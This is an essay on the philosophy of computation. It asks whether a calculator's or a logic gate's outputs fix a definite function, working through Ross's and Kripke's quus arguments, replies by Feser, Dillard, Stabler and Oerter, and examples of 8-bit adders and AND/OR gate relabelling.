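# Whether a machine's outputs belong to the machine or to its designer's mind

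## The question and the distinctions it needs

When someone keys 68 + 57 into a pocket calculator and the display shows 125, we ordinarily say that the calculator has added two numbers. Some philosophers deny this because, in their view, nothing in the circuit makes the operation addition rather than some other operation that gives the same result in this case. They hold that if the figures on the display stand for a sum at all, it is because people built the machine to produce sums and read its display that way. In the philosophy of mind, this claim is mainly used to argue that human thinking is not wholly physical: people add, no physical process is addition, so something other than a physical process goes on when people add. The same reasoning raises the question of who, if anyone, did the adding when the calculator showed 125.

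The philosopher James Ross (1992) wrote in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, "Some thinking (judgment) is determinate in a way no physical process can be." Edward Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, defines something as determinate if there is an objective fact about which of several possible meanings it has, and indeterminate if there is no such fact. Likewise, the function something carries out is determinate if there is an objective fact about which function it is. Addition is what Ross calls a pure function, an abstract operation that settles the result for every possible case, including those nobody will ever work out. In his example, a person who adds two elevens is doing what would have given forty-four with two twenty-twos. Suppose another operation agrees with addition on every pair of numbers anyone will ever key into this calculator and gives 5 for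 all the rest. It is modelled on Saul Kripke's "quus", which matches addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. The 125 on the calculator's display is consistent with both addition and the invented operation, but nothing can carry out both, because they differ in at least one possible case. Ross calls such functions incompossible.

Determinacy in this sense is different from causal determinism, as Feser warns. If a calculator always produces the same figures from the same keys, we can predict the figures, but that regularity doesn't establish whether they are a sum. Determinacy is also different from detail. Ross grants that physical events are in one way far more definite than thoughts, since the judgment that someone is knocking on my door could be true of endlessly many different knocks, while the actual knock has every one of its features. But he argues that no amount of such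 detail picks out one function. Finally, "indeterminate" does not mean "unknown". Peter Dillard, who has published two articles against Ross's argument, thinks it confuses the two. On his view, Ross shows at most that nobody could read a person's meaning off the physical facts, and those facts might still settle the meaning.

In a footnote, Ross names Aristotle's *On the Soul* (*De Anima*) as the ancestor of his argument. Aristotle reasons in chapter III.4 that mind can think anything, and so can have no character of its own that would get in the way. If it mixed with the body, it would take on some bodily quality, such as warmth or cold, or would have an organ, as sight has the eye, and he holds that it has none. Thomas Aquinas commented on the chapter in the thirteenth century and also gave his own argument, from the fact that the intellect knows universals, such as what all circles share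 apart from the matter of any one of them. Ross started instead from the definiteness of a single act of thought. He took his reasons for denying that physical things have such definiteness from Kripke, W. V. Quine and Nelson Goodman, twentieth-century philosophers who were not trying to support Aristotle's conclusion. He restated the argument in chapter 6 of *Thought and World* (2008). In an online text of that chapter, *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, the argument is central to the book and supports a further conclusion, that the principle of human life cannot perish by undergoing any change. Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, filled in steps that Ross had only sketched and defended the result against Dillard and others.

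### Three claims

Discussions of the calculator often run together three claims that need separate defence.

- The indeterminacy claim: the physical facts about a thing do not settle which function it carries out.
- The determinate-thought claim: some human thinking, such as adding, is of one definite function to the exclusion of its rivals.
- The maker claim: a machine does have a definite function, and has it from whoever made it.

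Taken together, the claims are that the engineer's thought is definite, the wiring is not, and the engineer gives the wiring a function. The figures on the display then have what philosophers call derived intentionality, so they are about a number only because a mind has given them that meaning. But some of the claims could be true even if others are false.

Ross accepts the indeterminacy claim and the determinate-thought claim but does not use the maker claim. On his account, nobody gives the calculator addition. Adding means carrying out addition and no function incompatible with it, and nothing in the calculator rules out the incompatible functions, so "the machine never adds". He comes closest to the maker claim when he writes that the sounds of a performance of Mahler's Second Symphony do not determine one score among its rivals "except by convention". He does not add that convention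 might also determine which function a calculator carries out.

Feser does say something like this. Dillard had objected that an and-gate and an or-gate, two of the basic circuits in computers, differ determinately and are entirely physical. Feser replied that whether a circuit is an and-gate or some other gate malfunctioning depends on the designer's intentions. He offers this as a defence of Ross, but he gives the circuit a function, which Ross does not. The two positions can be reconciled if the maker claim is limited to what a machine is for and leaves open what it does. A stopped clock still has the function of telling the time, and a calculator might likewise be *for* adding even though no adding ever goes on inside it.

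Other philosophers accept only the indeterminacy claim. Feser says that Quine, Bernard Williams and Daniel Dennett agree that physical facts leave content indeterminate, and conclude that human thought is indeterminate too. If they are right, the engineer never had one exact function in mind to give to the circuit. Kripke saw the same difficulty in appealing to what the programmer intended, which only moves the question to what the programmer had in mind.

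One can also accept that thought is determinate and reject the rest. Dillard, as Feser reports him, compares thought to cell division. A hypothetical process called "schmitosis" matches ordinary mitosis for some huge number of divisions and then produces a different set of chromosomes. Every division so far fits both descriptions, yet nobody concludes that cells do not really undergo mitosis, or that something non-physical is at work in them. Thought might likewise be physical and definite even though no one can derive its content from lower-level facts. If the same is true of circuits, as Dillard's remark about gates suggests, they can be definite without a maker's help. Feser answers that the comparison fails because mitosis has no meaning. That answer is hard to reconcile with Ross's article, because Ross extends the indeterminacy to falling bodies, which have no meaning either. Ross could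 give a better reply, since he allows that nature contains definite structures, such as benzene rings and carbon crystals, and denies only that they are pure functions.

Someone can also hold the maker claim on its own, though this is an odd position. Suppose an engineer gives a circuit its function entirely by drawing the diagram, testing the boards and throwing out those that output 5. These are physical events, so anyone who thinks they settle the function rejects the indeterminacy claim, provided that "the physical facts" include facts about how the circuit came to be. The same person might consistently doubt that any private act of thinking settles every possible sum.

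### Three verdicts on the 125

Did the machine add? Did the designer add through the machine? Or did no addition take place in the machine at all?

Anyone who rejects the indeterminacy claim can say that the machine added. So can anyone who, unlike Ross, counts reliably producing sums as adding. Ross grants that the calculator is reliable, perhaps more so than we are, and says this is why we use the same word for what it does and what we do. He compares it to a flight simulator, which really trains pilots although they don't really fly in it. The comparison gives him limited support, because a simulator takes nobody anywhere, whereas the 125 on the calculator's display will settle a bill as well as one worked out on paper. Ross would have to answer that it settles the bill because somebody takes it as a number. He insists that we add numbers, not numerals, and that a machine handles only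 signals.

The verdict that the designer did it through the machine needs both the maker claim and an account of how an agent acts by means of something else. The medieval account distinguishes a principal cause, which acts by its own power, from an instrumental cause, a tool that produces an effect by the power of whoever wields it. *Tools are for the worker* (Andrew Davison, 2024) applies the idea of an instrumental cause to machine learning. The calculator raises an obvious difficulty for the verdict, because its designer may never have thought about 68 + 57 and may have died years before anyone pressed the keys. A defender can answer that anyone who grasps addition grasps a rule that covers every sum, including this one, but grasping the rule is different from working out the sum. The person who chose the numbers and pressed the keys is also a rival candidate for the agent who acted through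 the machine.

Who did the adding is a separate question from who deserves the credit or blame. In the National Catholic Reporter, two professors compare AI developers with the God of medieval philosophy. They say that developers supply a system's "intellect" when they choose its learning methods, and they ask how the developer and the system might share responsibility. One could agree with them about responsibility and still think that the machine did its own computing, much as parents may have to answer for what their child did.

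Ross holds that no addition took place in the machine, which "adds the way puppets walk". Someone may still really add, such as an engineer checking the design or a user working the sum again by hand. The puppeteer, who corresponds to the designer in this image, is not walking either. He is moving his hands so that the puppet looks as if it is walking. A defender of the designer's part in the 125 therefore has to show that building a calculator is more closely related to adding than moving a puppet is to walking.

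### Sense and intellect, knowing and making

The determinate-thought claim covers less of the mind than its name suggests, because it leaves out perception and imagination. Aristotle separates thinking from perceiving because all animals perceive but few think, and because thought can be false, while perception of a sense's own objects, such as colour for sight, is free from error. He treats imagination as different again, since we can call up a picture at will but cannot choose our beliefs that way. Later writers in his tradition, whom Feser follows, use examples to sharpen the contrast between images and concepts. A mental picture of a circle has a particular size, but the concept of a circle applies to circles of every size. Nobody can picture 5,000,000 trees in a row as distinct from 4,999,999, yet we understand the larger number as clearly as we understand five.

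Feser needs this distinction to answer Kripke's sceptic, who points out that no inner picture or feeling fixes whether a person means plus. Feser agrees, but replies that pictures and feelings belong with sensation, on the bodily side of the mind. He also doesn't base his argument on consciousness, or on the mere fact that a mental state is about something, since a dog's desire for its food is about the food and he counts it as wholly material. The tree example shows that concepts are not pictures, but it leaves open whether they are physical, because a symbol in the brain need not be a picture. Feser replies that a word-like symbol would be worse off than a picture, because it has no more natural connection with what it stands for than the word "law" has with law. That reply is only about symbols considered by themselves, so someone who thinks that a symbol gets its content from its causes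 or surroundings will want a further argument, which Feser tries to give. The distinction still allows intellect to depend on images, and Aristotle himself holds that the soul never thinks without one.

A second distinction, within the intellect, is between speculative and practical knowledge. According to the encyclopedia article *Cognition, Speculative-Practical*, speculative knowledge concerns truth sought for its own sake, and practical knowledge concerns truth sought in order to do or make something. Aristotle distinguishes them by their purpose. Aquinas follows him and holds that both belong to a single power, the intellect, which can consider a truth or direct it to a piece of work. An engineer who designs a calculator knows addition in both ways, because she understands what a sum is and knows the circuit she means to build.

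Ross's examples of determinate thought (squaring a number, conjoining statements, reasoning from "if p then q" and "p" to "q") do not involve making anything. The maker claim depends on the other kind of knowledge, and definiteness in one does not guarantee definiteness in the other. An engineer may understand addition perfectly while intending a device that handles eight digits and shows an error beyond them. It is then unclear whether the function she gives it is addition or addition up to a limit. Ross treats human limits of memory and time as external to what a person does in adding. A defender of the maker claim could try to treat the eight-digit limit the same way, but the engineer put that limit into the design on purpose.

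### Artefacts and natural substances

The maker claim also relies on Aristotle's contrast between artefacts and natural substances. An artefact is a made thing whose purpose comes from a maker or user. The European Conservative's *Artificial Intelligence and Christian Culture* illustrates Aquinas's view with a house. People arrange stone, wood and metal, each with its own nature, into a structure that those natures would not produce by themselves, and the house tends to fall back into its materials. A natural substance has its tendencies in itself. In Feser's example, the phosphorus in a match head tends towards flame because of its chemistry, not because anyone assigned it that end. Feser concludes that because a computer is an artefact, its makers impose its function on it from outside.

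Dillard objected that if a match really tends towards flame rather than something else, then at least one physical process seems to be determinate, and the indeterminacy claim is false as a claim about everything physical. Feser replies that a form in matter only approximates the ideal version that an intellect abstracts from it, so the match's tendency is approximate too. This reply preserves the indeterminacy claim, but the match's tendency is still definite enough to produce flame, though not to single out one equation from all its rivals. On the Aristotelian view, a calculator also has tendencies of this sort, but they are the tendencies of its silicon, copper and plastic, and none is directed towards sums.

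## Why an adding machine may not be adding

Ross's case for the indeterminacy claim starts from functions that philosophers invented to agree with addition in every case anyone has checked. The claim looks false at first, because a calculator that gives 125 for 68 + 57 today will give 125 tomorrow, and anyone with the circuit diagram can work out its output for numbers nobody has tried.

### Quus, grue and gavagai

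Kripke introduced quus in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), in a puzzle about what a person means by "plus". Its full definition is:

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Quus gives the same answer as plus when both numbers are less than 57, and otherwise gives 5. So 56 quus 56 is 112, but 68 quus 57 is 5. If someone has never worked with a number as large as 57, all her past sums fit both functions. Kripke's sceptic asks what makes it true that she meant plus all along, so that answering 125 to "68 plus 57" agrees with her past use and answering 5 does not. If she has worked with larger numbers, the sceptic can pick a higher threshold. The same question arises for a calculator.

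If a calculator shows 125 for 68 + 57, it seems not to be computing quus with a threshold of 57. Ross therefore alters quus so that its results differ from sums only after the machine's lifetime. In another example, the result is x + y for the first 10⁴⁰ years and x + y + 1 after that, by which time he expects the universe to have ended. (His formula compares y with a span of years, but his remark about the universe suggests that he means a date.) If someone scraps the calculator in 2040, everything it ever displayed will fit both addition and a function that differs from addition starting in 2041.

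Ross adds that the late divergence merely illustrates the problem. If a machine were quadding, its first result would already be a quaddition, even though it equaled the sum. The later results would only reveal which function the machine had been carrying out all along. So he holds that the indeterminacy is present in every single case.

Ross took the general pattern from Goodman, who invented the colour word "grue". Before some time t, a thing is grue if it is green, and after t it is grue if it is blue. If t is the start of the year 2100, every green emerald anyone has seen is also grue, so our evidence that emeralds are green is equally evidence that they are grue. But if they are grue, they will be blue after 2100 begins. Goodman wanted to know why we are entitled to expect green. Ross uses the example to argue that any record of what a process has done fits two incompatible descriptions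 equally well, just as more than one curve can always be drawn through a finite set of points. More data doesn't help, and he thinks even the history of the entire cosmos would fit both descriptions.

In Quine's example, a linguist translating an unfamiliar language hears someone say "gavagai" when a rabbit is present. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "temporal stage of a rabbit", and the linguist could make any of these work by adjusting her translation of the rest of the language. Quine thought that behaviour was the only possible evidence, and concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. Ross's article mentions Quine but not this example, which Feser supplies.

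Quine's "gavagai" example is less useful than quus for arguing about machines. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit parts and a rabbit stage, so all three translations fit the same situations, whereas plus and quus give different answers, 125 and 5, to the same problem. The example is more about what a sign stands for than which function a device carries out. It also depends on Quine's behaviourism, and Kripke pointed out that someone who isn't a behaviourist can take the result as a reason to reject behaviourism. Feser gives most weight to Kripke for this reason.

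### Ross's argument about machines

Ross starts from the fact that different machines can do the same sum. Addition can't be the turning of gears in a mechanical adder, because then an electronic calculator couldn't add. If machines add at all, addition must be some function that the gears and the circuits have in common. But the gears and the circuits would have to rule out every function that is incompatible with addition. Their outputs could do that only if the machines produced all of them, and addition has infinitely many cases. Even an endless run wouldn't be enough, because two functions can agree on all the even numbers and differ on the odd ones. For Ross, the heart of the matter is that a machine can't do everything it actually does and also everything it might have done instead.

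He also denies that producing the right outputs is enough to count as adding. He imagines a device that goes to an address, takes out an envelope containing the answer in code, and hands it over unopened. This device could give the same results as an adder without adding anything. But the example is a problem for him, because the envelope device differs physically from an ordinary calculator in how it works inside. If how a device works determines whether it adds, perhaps a calculator's inner workings can rule out the rival functions even though its outputs can't.

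A blogger complains in *More on the Ross/Feser argument* (2013) that Ross treats the calculator as a black box and never considers how it works inside. That isn't quite fair, because Ross does say that a physical process stays formally vague however "minutely you describe its innermost mechanisms". But he doesn't show why, and a description of the inner workings would seem to rule out at least some rival functions.

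### An 8-bit adder

An 8-bit adder is a circuit that takes two eight-digit binary numbers and gives an eight-digit result. The largest number it can represent is 255. In binary, 200 is 11001000 and 100 is 01100100. Their sum, 300, is 100101100, which has nine digits. The adder keeps the last eight, 00101100, which represent 44.

We can describe the circuit as adding, in which case 44 is wrong because the sum was too big and the circuit overflowed. We can also describe it as adding modulo 256, where the count goes back to 0 after 255, much as the hours on a clock start again after twelve. The answer is then right, since 44 is the remainder when 300 is divided by 256, and a working adder is right for all 65,536 pairs of numbers it can take. One reader commented under a blog post by Feser that repeatedly adding 1 never gets you back to where you started in ordinary arithmetic, but it does in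 a register that overflows. Another reader, a computer scientist, concluded that all computers quadd at the level of their basic instructions.

The two descriptions agree about every transistor and every output, and both are plausible. When a program is totalling a bill, programmers treat the 44 as a bug, but when it is tracking an angle, they may want the count to wrap round. Many adders also send the ninth digit out on a separate wire. This doesn't prove that the circuit is for ordinary addition, because someone doing modular arithmetic can read the wire as a sign that the count has gone past 255, and is free to ignore it. A third description is also possible, because programmers often let patterns that begin with 1 stand for negative numbers. The pattern 11001000 then means −56, and 44 is the ordinary sum of −56 and 100.

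Still, the adder doesn't fully support Ross's argument. His argument about outputs relies on functions with infinitely many cases, and addition modulo 256 has only 65,536. Someone could test them all in well under a second. Any rival function on the same numbers has to differ for at least one pair, so the test would exclude it. The remaining rivals either change with the date, and so depend on more than the two numbers, or extend to numbers the circuit can't take. Ross says that one can always run a function again, but rerunning a finite function only gives the same results. So if a physical process can carry out a definite function at all, a small finite one is the best candidate. That would not make the circuit an ordinary adder, because in ordinary addition 200 + 100 is 300.

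### Kripke on malfunction

Kripke's argument about machines was aimed at functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, not what it is made of, just as the same program can run on gears or circuits. He hinted at the argument in a long footnote to his 1982 book and developed it in lectures that are still unpublished. Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, and Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, explain it from recordings and a transcript. Buechner's chapter needs some care as evidence of Kripke's own views, because Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View*, says that the chapter separates Kripke's points from Buechner's own only where it quotes Kripke directly.

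Burgess sets out the argument as three difficulties, using multiplication as his example. Suppose we say a program multiplies if it gives the product of any two numbers. Real devices have limited storage, and Kripke explained in his lecture that a device with fixed storage can add but can't multiply. When we add two long numbers on paper, column by column, we only have to remember whether to carry a 1, however long the numbers are, but when we multiply, we have to keep track of more as the numbers get longer. So limited storage alone doesn't prevent a machine from adding, provided the digits arrive one column at a time, and the 8-bit limit comes from one particular design.

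A functionalist might compare the mind to a Turing machine, which has unlimited storage. But a Turing machine is an abstract program, and any physical machine that runs it will sometimes malfunction and eventually break down. Burgess invents "nultiplication", which gives the product for numbers below N and 0 otherwise, where N is larger than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. Everything a multiplying machine does before it breaks down fits nultiplication as well as multiplication. We could invent a similar rival to addition for a machine that adds column by column.

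A machine malfunctions only if it fails to do what it ought to do, so whether it is malfunctioning depends on which program we consider it to be running. This is Kripke's reply to the obvious suggestion that a machine multiplies if it would give products as long as it didn't malfunction, and Burgess considers it the most important point in the discussion. Unlike "it is hot", "it is malfunctioning" is incomplete until we add "considered as running this program". The physical facts may well determine that the 8-bit adder goes wrong at 200 + 100 considered as an ordinary adder and goes right considered as a modular one, but they don't determine which way to consider it.

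Buechner describes the same difficulty as a circle. To find out which function a machine computes, we have to idealise its behaviour by ignoring breakdowns, but to know what counts as a breakdown we already have to know the function. So an output of 125 doesn't rule out Kripke's original quus, because the machine could be a quus machine that malfunctioned. In his later paper, Buechner describes a branching tree of possibilities, because we can count each step of a machine's run as either normal working or a breakdown.

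Burgess says we seldom notice this because the machines we meet have designers who intended a particular program, and didn't fall from the sky. One reader of Feser's blog illustrated the point with a fuse, which is meant to blow, though nobody wants a calculator's circuits to do so.

Another reader objected that we can tell from a cow's body that it is sick or dead, so an engineer ought to be able to tell from a calculator's parts that it is broken. An Aristotelian like Feser can answer that the cow has a nature of its own that sets a standard of health, while the calculator doesn't. Burgess couldn't give that answer, because he holds that since Darwin we can say that the heart pumps blood but not that it is *for* pumping blood. So the two would disagree about the cow, although both support Kripke's argument and agree that we can't tell from a calculator's physics alone when it is malfunctioning.

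#### Stabler's reply

The computer scientist Edward Stabler, who had attended one of Kripke's talks, replied three years after the 1984 lectures. In *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, Stabler (1987) argues that the standard account of computing avoids the circle. On this account, roughly, a system computes a function if we can match its physical inputs and outputs with the function's, and if the laws of physics guarantee that it would produce the right output for each input under normal operating conditions. His example is a wire that receives some number of electrical pulses at one end and sends out the same number at the other. He says it computes the identity function, which returns whatever number it is given.

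Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, uses this example against Stabler. He supposes that the wire can carry at most ten pulses and that nothing comes out if more go in. Its behaviour then fits "quidentity", which returns small numbers unchanged and gives 0 for larger ones. (His cut-off is just below ten, so we have to raise it by one to fit the wire.) On a planet where quidentity is the standard rule, people would think the wire is an excellent quidentity device, while we think it is a limited identity device. Ramos-Díaz argues that nothing in the wire makes either group wrong. Appealing to "normal operation" doesn't help, because on that planet an eleventh pulse getting through would be a fault.

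The charge of circularity is a little too strong. Stabler could list his conditions without mentioning any function: a range of temperatures, an unbroken wire, and a conductor that can carry any number of pulses. Physics would then fix what the wire would do. But the actual wire has no such conductor, so somebody has to choose to imagine that improvement rather than one that keeps the cut-off and makes it more reliable. The 8-bit adder requires the same choice. If we imagine it without wear and tear, it adds perfectly modulo 256, but to get ordinary addition we have to imagine more digits, which makes it a different circuit. So Stabler's account can give a machine a definite function relative to a list of conditions, but it still needs a reason to prefer one list.

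Burgess discusses an idea from David Lewis and his followers that some distinctions belong to the world itself, like the planes along which a crystal splits. If multiplication is natural in this sense and nultiplication isn't, a machine might count as multiplying because multiplication is the natural function closest to what it does. Kripke had worried that human standards of simplicity would themselves need interpreting, but Lewis's distinctions are meant to be independent of us. Burgess can reply only with disbelief, and asks whether Kripke could do better. Even if Lewis is right, his idea would do more to exclude nultiplication than to settle whether the 8-bit adder adds or adds modulo 256, since mathematicians study both functions and neither looks contrived.

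### Does the argument show only a limit on our evidence?

Dillard argued in 2011 that Ross confuses the indeterminate with the unknown, and repeated the charge in reply to Feser in *Ross revisited* (2014). On this view, there may be a fact about which function a calculator carries out even if its record fits several functions.

Some of the wording on Ross's side invites this objection. Feser concedes that philosophers usually keep "underdetermination", one of Ross's terms, for cases where the evidence doesn't decide between theories. Buechner describes his circle in terms of what we know. In the later paper, Buechner separates weak scepticism, which allows that some source of evidence could settle the matter, from strong scepticism, which rules this out, and tries to show that the argument about computers isn't just the weak kind. But even if no evidence could settle the matter, Dillard could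 still say that there is a fact we can't know.

Feser replies that Ross and Kripke both say they are claiming more than a limit on what we can know. Ross calls the indeterminacy physical and logical, "not just epistemically" so, and Kripke says that even an omniscient God's knowledge couldn't establish whether a person who used "plus" in the past meant plus or quus. These statements clarify their claim but don't prove it. Feser also argues that when a geometry teacher says there are no perfect circles in the material world, it would be absurd to answer that there may be some and we just lack the evidence.

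The comparison is not very close. A circle drawn on a blackboard only approximates a perfect circle because it has a different, slightly wobbly shape, whereas Ross claims that one process fits two exact functions equally well. Ross separates the two ideas in his article, saying that the idealised character of physical laws doesn't affect his point, although Feser notes that Ross uses it as support in his later book.

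Kripke's point about malfunction gives a better reply. Suppose an engineer knows every transistor in the 8-bit adder and everything it will ever output. She could still describe the 44 as either an error or a correct answer, and it is hard to see what further measurement would help. Dillard's comparison with cell division suggests that he could call the adder's function one more physical fact. But a cell's parts give us good reason to say that the process is mitosis and not schmitosis, because nothing in the cell counts its divisions and changes the chromosomes after some huge number of them. The adder's function would be a fact that makes no difference to any of its parts or outputs, and Dillard would need to give us a reason to believe in it.

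### Does a full physical description settle the function?

Robert Oerter, a physicist who argued with Feser about Ross on their blogs, thinks that a machine's inner workings do determine which function it computes. In *What Does Ross Say?*, Oerter (2013) quotes Feser's distinction between the claim that there is no fact about which function a system computes and the claim that its physical properties alone don't determine the function. In a further post, Oerter asks which physical facts Ross has in mind. If Ross means the facts we happen to know, they do leave the function open, but little follows from that. If he means all the physical facts, he is wrong in Oerter's view, because those facts, quantum effects aside, determine what the machine would output for every pair of numbers, including pairs that nobody ever enters.

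Oerter's example is a program stored in a computer's memory. We can read the program and work out what the computer would have given for numbers it never received. Feser had pointed out that a wire might burn out, making the output differ from what we would expect from the program. Oerter answers that a more detailed description would include the wire's condition and let us predict the failure. In that case, he says, the computer would be carrying out something like quaddition.

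One part of Ross's argument has a serious problem, the claim that a machine's process could be fully determinate only if every output of the function occurred. A glass can be fragile even if no one ever drops it, and before anyone presses a key, a calculator can already be such that it would show 125 for 68 + 57. If we go by what a machine would output, its construction rules out every function that differs from addition for numbers it can take while it is working. These include a great many functions, among them quus with a threshold of 57.

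Some alternatives to addition still can't be ruled out. A calculator with room for eight digits has no output for longer numbers that would show whether it is adding or doing something that differs from addition only there. Oerter's answer about the burnt-out wire also creates a problem for anyone who wants to say that calculators add. Every calculator will fail at some point, so by his reasoning each of them has been carrying out something other than addition all along. Two calculators from the same production line would have different functions if one was going to fail sooner. A faulty calculator might also give 4 for 2 + 2 in the morning and 7 in the afternoon. Its output would then be a function only if we counted the time and the state of its parts as inputs, along with the two numbers.

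So Oerter comes close to Ross's conclusion about the calculator but rejects Ross's reason for it. On Oerter's view, there is a fact about what the machine does, but a machine that will fail isn't adding. He could avoid this result by leaving failures out of the description, but then he would have to say what counts as a failure, which would raise Kripke's question again.

### Do causal powers make physical things determinate?

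Dillard's other objection was that a match's tendency towards flame seems determinate. Feser replies that such tendencies are only approximate, and also argues that something can be directed at an outcome without that outcome being determinate. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, some structure in a dog's brain evolved because it helped dogs to get meat. The dog will be just as satisfied and well fed if we give it tinned meat, or a vegetable product that looks, smells and tastes the same. So there is no fact about whether the structure represents meat in particular. Feser makes the same point about vague words, which indicate a range of meanings without picking out one.

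This may be a good reply to someone who thinks that dogs have concepts, but Dillard's match doesn't represent anything. Real causal powers are supposed to settle what the match would do, even in circumstances that never arise. A match that nobody strikes would still have lit if someone had struck it. Ross, however, holds that a body falling in a vacuum fits some rival to the law of free fall just as well as the law itself, because the rival differs only in cases that don't happen. Someone who believes in causal powers can reply that the rival is false, because the body wouldn't fall that way in those cases.

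Dillard's objection therefore has much the same effect as Oerter's. Ross is wrong to treat all the cases that never happen as open, at least if he accepts the powers that other Aristotelians accept. But a calculator's powers don't single out addition either. It has no tendency to give the sums of numbers that it can't hold, and its tendency to wear out is as real as its tendency to show 125 and belongs to the same silicon and copper.

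### From "no fact settles which" to "none of them"

Suppose the physical facts don't rule out every function incompatible with addition. According to Ross, Kripke concludes that there is no fact about whether the machine adds. Ross thinks Kripke should have concluded that it doesn't add, because adding excludes every function incompatible with addition.

Feser has described Ross's view more mildly. In the passage that Oerter quotes, Feser says Ross isn't denying that a pocket calculator is really adding and not "quadding". That can't be the right reading of Ross's article, where he writes, "The machine cannot in principle add."

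Ross's step from "it is indeterminate whether the machine is adding" to "the machine is not adding" isn't valid as it stands. If a patch of colour is on the border between red and orange, there may be no fact about which it is, but it doesn't follow that the patch is definitely not red.

Ramos-Díaz gives a fuller argument for the step, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a machine carries out some mathematical rule, and does so purely because of its physical properties.
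2. Those properties don't exclude a rival rule that is incompatible with it.
3. So the machine carries out the rival as well.
4. Nothing can carry out two incompatible rules at the same time and in the same respect.
5. So the machine doesn't carry out any such rule purely because of its physical properties.

His slogan is "If it realizes all, it realizes none." Step 3 does not follow from step 2 alone, because failing to exclude a rule is not the same as carrying it out. The argument needs the stronger premise that the physical properties support both rules equally, so that if they are enough for one, they are enough for the other. The wire and the two planets are meant to make that premise plausible, and if we grant it, the argument works.

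Even then, the conclusion is weaker than Ross's. It allows that a machine could carry out a rule partly because of something besides its physical properties. Ramos-Díaz thinks this happens, and that the intentions of designers or the practices of users settle what the physics leaves open. Ross's conclusion that the machine never adds also requires that nothing besides its physical properties could help make it add. In the article he assumes that whatever goes on in an adding machine is entirely physical, and he doesn't ask whether people outside the machine could help make it addition.

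Ramos-Díaz argues that saying the machine carries out both rules leads to contradiction, because the rules require different outputs in further cases. He is right if carrying out a rule means being set to follow it in every case, but we often mean less. We say that a calculator adds because it reliably gives sums for the numbers we can enter. In that sense it also carries out a quus-like function with a threshold far beyond its display, without contradiction, because the two functions give the same result for every number it can take.

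Ross has a stricter idea of addition, which requires the whole pure function to be present in a single act of adding. By this standard, he hardly needs quus to show that calculators don't add, because nothing in an eight-digit calculator determines the answer to a sum with a thousand digits. He bases the standard on human reasoning. He thinks a valid inference must have a form that would never lead from truth to falsehood, whatever the subject, and that people really do reason this way. Someone who doubts that people meet the standard has little reason to hold calculators to it.

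Ross still has to explain why we should call what a calculator does *simulated addition*. By his own argument, its results fit equally well with a version of quus that differs from addition only in remote cases, so it simulates that too. If, as he says, we call what the machine does "adding" because its results reliably match ours, then even "simulated addition" describes the calculator in terms of its users.

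## Whether circuits fix the computation they perform

In *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism* (2011), Dillard avoids most of the complications of calculators by comparing an and-gate with an or-gate. A logic gate is a tiny circuit, typically with two input wires and one output wire, each at either a high or a low voltage. Two inputs have only four combinations, so anyone with a voltmeter can test them all, leaving no untested case where a quus-like function could give a different output.

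### One gate, two truth tables

Some logic gates output a high voltage only when both inputs are high. To say what such a gate computes, we have to decide which voltage stands for 1 and which for 0.

| First input | Second input | Output | If high means 1 | If low means 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
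| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

Suppose a gate's output voltage is high when both inputs are high, and low otherwise. If high means 1, the gate computes AND. If low means 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the gate computes OR. Engineers use both conventions and call them positive and negative logic. The gate can be read both ways because "a OR b" is logically equivalent to "NOT (NOT a AND NOT b)", and swapping 1 and 0 on every wire adds a NOT to each input and to the output. The blog post *Interpreting AND as OR* (2019) compares the swap to multiplying a number by −1, and points out that the gate itself doesn't change.

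Dillard is partly right that the two kinds of gate differ determinately. A gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high differs physically from one whose output is high when at least one input is high. Whether high counts as true or as false, one of them computes AND and the other OR. But the physical difference doesn't settle which is the and-gate, because changing the convention swaps their names. This relabelling gives Feser a better answer to Dillard than his appeal to malfunction, since it works for a gate that never malfunctions.

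The voltages still limit which functions the gate can compute. There are sixteen functions from two binary inputs to one binary output. Even if we choose a convention separately for each of the three wires, this gate can compute only eight of them. In all eight, one row of the truth table has a different output from the other three, because the gate's output voltage is different in one row. Exclusive or (XOR) gives 1 when exactly one input is 1, so its output is 1 in two rows and 0 in the other two, and no choice of labels will make this gate compute it.

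Some circuits compute the same function under both conventions. An inverter, which turns high into low and low into high, computes NOT whether high means 1 or 0, provided we use the same convention for its input and output. Such circuits are rare. Of the sixteen functions of two inputs, only four stay the same when we swap the conventions, and each of those ignores one of its inputs. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021) similarly conclude in *The Indeterminacy of Computation* that, except in special cases, the dynamics of a physical system do not determine which function it computes.

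This problem differs from the quus problem, where the right test would distinguish plus from quus if we could run it and knew that the machine was working properly. With the gate, we keep every voltage the same in every possible case and change only what the voltages stand for, so Oerter's complete physical description does not help us choose between AND and OR. The relabelling also does not require an infinite function or a distant future. However, this problem looks easier to solve, since a line on the data sheet saying that high means 1 seems to be enough, unless we ask, with Kripke's sceptic, what the engineer meant by "1".

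We can relabel the 8-bit adder too. Given the patterns for 200 and 100, it produces the pattern for 44. If we read every high voltage as 0 and every low voltage as 1, the inputs are 55 and 155 and the output is 211, which is 55 + 155 + 1. Under this reading, the circuit always gives one more than the sum, modulo 256.

### Can a rock run a program?

So far we have assumed that the gate has two relevant states, high and low. John Searle and Hilary Putnam questioned even that kind of assumption. According to the philosopher Schweizer, Searle argued that we can interpret virtually any system as following virtually any program, and Putnam tried to prove that we can interpret every open physical system as realising every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them.

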